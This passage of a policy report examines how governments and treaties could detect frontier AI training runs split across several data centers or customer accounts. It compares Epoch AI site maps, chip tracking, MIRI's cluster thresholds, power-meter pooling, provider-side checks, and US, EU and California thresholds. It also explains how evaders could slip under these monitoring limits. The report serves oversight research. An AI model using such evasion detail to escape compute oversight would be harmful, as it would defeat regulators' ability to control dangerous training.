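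The disagreement is partly about who might break the rules. Heim and Pilz mainly discuss companies that buy or rent chips on the open market. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that already has the chips and would accept a 30 percent higher cost to violate a treaty. Scher and Thiergart concede that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. Heim and Pilz also rely on records of chip purchases.

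### What a map of large sites can show

Heim and Pilz are right that the largest sites are difficult to keep secret. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A later version covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Iowa and Nebraska. A small group of researchers found the sites, mostly from public sources. A government could also use customs records and utility data.

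A monitor can use a map of this kind to see where a large run could take place, decide which companies to question, and spot construction months before the chips arrive. But the map doesn't show what work a site is doing, because one site can run many jobs at once or serve several users, as Epoch AI warns. It also doesn't show how much power a site uses. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At a site with 1,000 MW of IT power, that range spans 200 MW, nearly the 220 MW that the computing equipment in the example run needs.

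The map also shows little about which sites work together. Epoch AI usually counts buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Google's four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska are more than 10 km apart, so they would normally be separate entries even if they trained one model.

Heim and Pilz's argument therefore applies to detecting large sites, but not to detecting a training run split among them. A monitor can know every large campus a company owns without knowing that six of them are training the same model. Tracking chips would not reveal this either, because the chips at a registered campus are where the records say they should be. The monitor would need evidence about the workload, from the provider or from instruments at the site.

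### Small sites and missing chips

The case for tracking chips is strongest for small sites. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if its planned IT power is at least about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so a 6 MW site would be far too small to include. It would also resemble many ordinary data centers, since Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW.

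The construction of fiber links would help less than Transformer's article suggests, because low-communication training could probably use existing connections.

The chips themselves are harder to do without. At MIRI's estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. Few organizations could pay that, and the purchase would leave records with the manufacturer, the seller and the bank. With so few possible buyers, the chips are easier to track.

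Tracking would have to be very accurate, though. Governments and companies often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single H100. The example run's 110,000 newer GPUs amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's count of chips sold exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The example run would need less than 2 percent of that total. That count relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, so it could easily be wrong by more than 2 percent.

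Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity its database covers by comparing the chips at known sites with all chips sold. Its estimate for December 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so 21 to 70 percent of capacity is likely to be at sites the database does not include. Most of that capacity is probably in legitimate data centers that nobody has mapped yet. To find a missing set of chips, a government would need records of individual chips from the factory to their current location, and inspections to confirm those records.

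### How MIRI defines a cluster

A rule can cover linked sites by defining them as one cluster. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor all large groups of AI chips. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

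In the original draft, a group of chips is a "covered chip cluster" if its combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbps, or if they are networked to work together. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory threshold, so a group below the speed threshold can still be covered.

| Test | What it catches |
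| --- | --- |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Any group of chips fast enough to matter, including a single modern rack |
| Chips in the same place | A small site, even if it has no fast outside link |
| More than 25 Gbps between servers | Linked sites at any distance |
| Chips networked to work together | Sites that share a job over slower links |
| More than 1,280 GB of chip memory (added in 2026) | A group that is below the speed limit but could hold a large model |

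The speed limit is very low compared with a frontier run. Each of the example run's 1,530 racks is equivalent to about 180 H100s, eleven times the limit, so every rack would be subject to registration even if the run were divided among a thousand sites. A cluster at the limit would draw about 19 kilowatts, too little to pick out from a substation's readings. The proposal therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, although Scher and colleagues include power monitoring among the ways to find them.

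Scher and colleagues chose the limit so that training a powerful model on unregistered chips would take too long. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach that at full speed, and almost seven years at an MFU of 30 percent. But the treaty would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and an unregistered cluster of the same size could pass that threshold in 24 days at 30 percent MFU.

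Scher and colleagues set the bandwidth limit at 25 Gbps because almost no internet connection outside a data center is that fast, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The example run's synchronous traffic averages 3.2 Tbps, more than a hundred times the limit. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduces the average to 32 Gbps, just above the limit, and also sending 4-bit values reduces it to 8 Gbps.

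For that reason, the definition also includes chips networked to work together, whatever their bandwidth. This makes the sites legally one cluster, but this condition is the hardest to check because proving that two sites share a job requires traffic records, software logs or a witness.

For large cloud providers, the bandwidth condition may be too broad to be informative. If it refers to a link's capacity, almost any two of Microsoft's or Google's AI sites would qualify, and all of a provider's AI chips could count as one cluster. Inspectors would then have a reason to demand records from every site, but they could not tell from this condition alone which sites are training a model together.

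### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The original definition prohibited more than inspectors could discover. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that an evader could train one model across many small groups of chips, each below the speed limit. This would break the treaty because the groups would be working together, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could claim it was unrelated to any other. Rahman found that training a frontier-scale model this way would be expensive but feasible.

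A group of chips has to store the part of the model it trains, along with that part's gradients and optimizer records. Chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory, so a limit on speed alone does not fix how large a model a group can hold. MIRI therefore set a separate memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. A full checkpoint of the example model takes about 14 terabytes, eleven times the limit. A group under the limit could hold only a small part of the model and would have to exchange data with other groups far more often.

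According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a hidden run and requires five times as many groups of chips. By these figures, evasion is easier to notice but still possible, although MIRI says the change "closes the distributed training loophole". The larger number of locations may matter more than the added cost, since each one needs equipment, a building, electricity and technicians who might talk.

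MIRI relies on other measures besides the definition. It expects governments to locate most existing chips when the treaty begins, and the treaty would protect and reward whistleblowers. The United States and China could also demand inspections at suspicious sites, where evidence from one group might lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman adds forensic accounting to find spending on chips and buildings.

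These measures are far more intrusive than reading electricity meters. A university laboratory or small company might own sixteen H100s, so a treaty would affect many organizations that have no connection to frontier AI. The 2024 US proposal set its cluster threshold thousands of times higher and targeted a handful of large companies.

### What it takes to pool the evidence

If a run is split across large registered sites, a monitor could add up their meter readings, which usually makes the run easier to detect. To choose the right meters, the monitor needs records of common ownership, but these may not be enough because the company using a site may not own it. At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Anthropic uses both Amazon's New Carlisle site and SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, so a monitor who grouped sites by owner would not add those two sites'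 readings together. A joint run across them is unlikely because they have different chips, but a company could also use two sites that have different owners and are both full of NVIDIA GPUs.

A useful register would list who owns each building, who owns the chips and who rents them. The 2024 US proposal would have created part of such a register. Every quarter, companies would have reported the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters, along with activities planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The government could then have learned of a 100-day run before it started.

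The monitor then needs comparable meter data. Fifteen-minute averages are enough to compare total loads if all utilities use the same intervals and record time the same way. Comparing the power pattern within training steps requires faster meters with synchronized clocks. If a run uses sites in different states, someone also needs the authority to collect data from utilities in each state. Published data is little help if it omits site names, as UK Power Networks' load profiles do.

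National borders make linked sites harder to monitor, because a government cannot order foreign utilities to hand over data. If half of a run's sites are in another country, each government might see only half of the added load. An international body could combine the readings without publishing them, but states may refuse to share detailed power data from military or other sensitive sites.

The provider knows which chips a job uses, what those chips were doing before, and whether the displaced work moved to another site, none of which electricity meters can show. A willing provider could answer a question about one customer in an afternoon. But when the provider trains its own model, inspectors need a way to check what it tells them.

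MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests attaching a second computer to each AI chip to monitor it. It calls secure chips a good subject for early research because indirect evidence is hard to make reliable against an opponent trying to deceive the monitor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for the machine-learning conference ICML describes a device that would tap every data cable entering or leaving a facility and record coded fingerprints of the data. Auditors could later ask the owner to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match. Records from the links between two sites could help establish whether the provider had declared a joint run. Neither system is in routine use.

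### Runs split among customer accounts

When the developer rents its chips, the provider may already have enough information to detect a split run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, compares splitting a run to dividing a bank deposit into smaller amounts to avoid a reporting limit. A developer might spread the work over several accounts or providers, or run it as a series of shorter jobs.

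One proposal is to set thresholds for a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training, so slow links alone would not rule it out. If the legal limit were 10^26 operations, monitors would flag jobs starting at 10^24, because many smaller jobs could add up to a prohibited one.

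The provider then adds up the compute used by a customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, someone inspects the jobs. If the example run were split evenly across six accounts, each would use 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for the provider to flag them all without linking them to each other.

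Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary synchronous training. For the example run, a threshold of one-thousandth of that traffic would be 3.5 petabytes. Synchronizing every 100 steps with 4-bit values would still send 8.6 petabytes each way, so the check should work for low-communication training too. They note one exception, a method in which the parts of a model train almost independently and exchange almost no data. Researchers have tried this method with small models, but it is untested on frontier models.

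The same threshold would flag many innocent transfers. Hourly backups of the example model would send about 34 petabytes in 100 days. A customer that runs a hundred unrelated jobs of 10^24 operations one after another would also reach the limit. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to need inspection. But they support their method with arguments rather than tests on providers' records, so nobody knows how many alarms it would produce.

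Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that providers verify who their customers are, and that they share reports with each other or a regulator. Providers already collect most of the technical data, but Seferis and Fist say that this sharing is only partly in place. Without shared reports, a customer who used two providers would appear as two smaller customers. Their method also offers little protection when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google and Meta.

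### Legal thresholds for models and clusters

Existing laws mostly avoid the problem of linked sites by counting a model's total training computation, regardless of how many sites were used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the count.

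The US has also tried to define clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered only machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 Gbit/s. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal dropped the single-data-center requirement and, as Mayer Brown (2024) notes, raised the bandwidth threshold. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes the proposal's definition as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if site A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

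| Rule | Threshold for a model | Definition of a cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second in one data center, links above 100 Gbps |
| US proposal (2024, never finalized) | 10^26 operations | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 Gbps |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | None |
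| MIRI's draft treaty (2025, changed in 2026) | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | More than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB, joined by location, links above 25 Gbps or shared work |

The definition of a cluster could have decided whether the example run's hardware was reportable. Its GPUs have a combined theoretical speed of 5.5 × 10^20 operations per second. If they were split evenly across six sites with no other hardware, each site would have 9.2 × 10^19, just below the US threshold. The 2024 proposal would have treated the sites as one cluster if their links were fast enough and counted as "data center networking". It is unclear from that phrase whether long-distance links count. The developer would have had to report the run itself either way, because it performs fourteen times the threshold of 10^26 operations.

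A threshold for total computation depends on honest reporting unless someone can check the reported total. Suppose an inspector has electricity records for only one of the six sites and knows that 120 gigawatt-hours went into training there. At the MFU of real runs, that site performed between 1.4 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to show that the model exceeded the American and European thresholds. If the legal limit were 10^27 FLOP, the developer would appear to have complied, and the inspector would need records from the other five sites to detect a violation.
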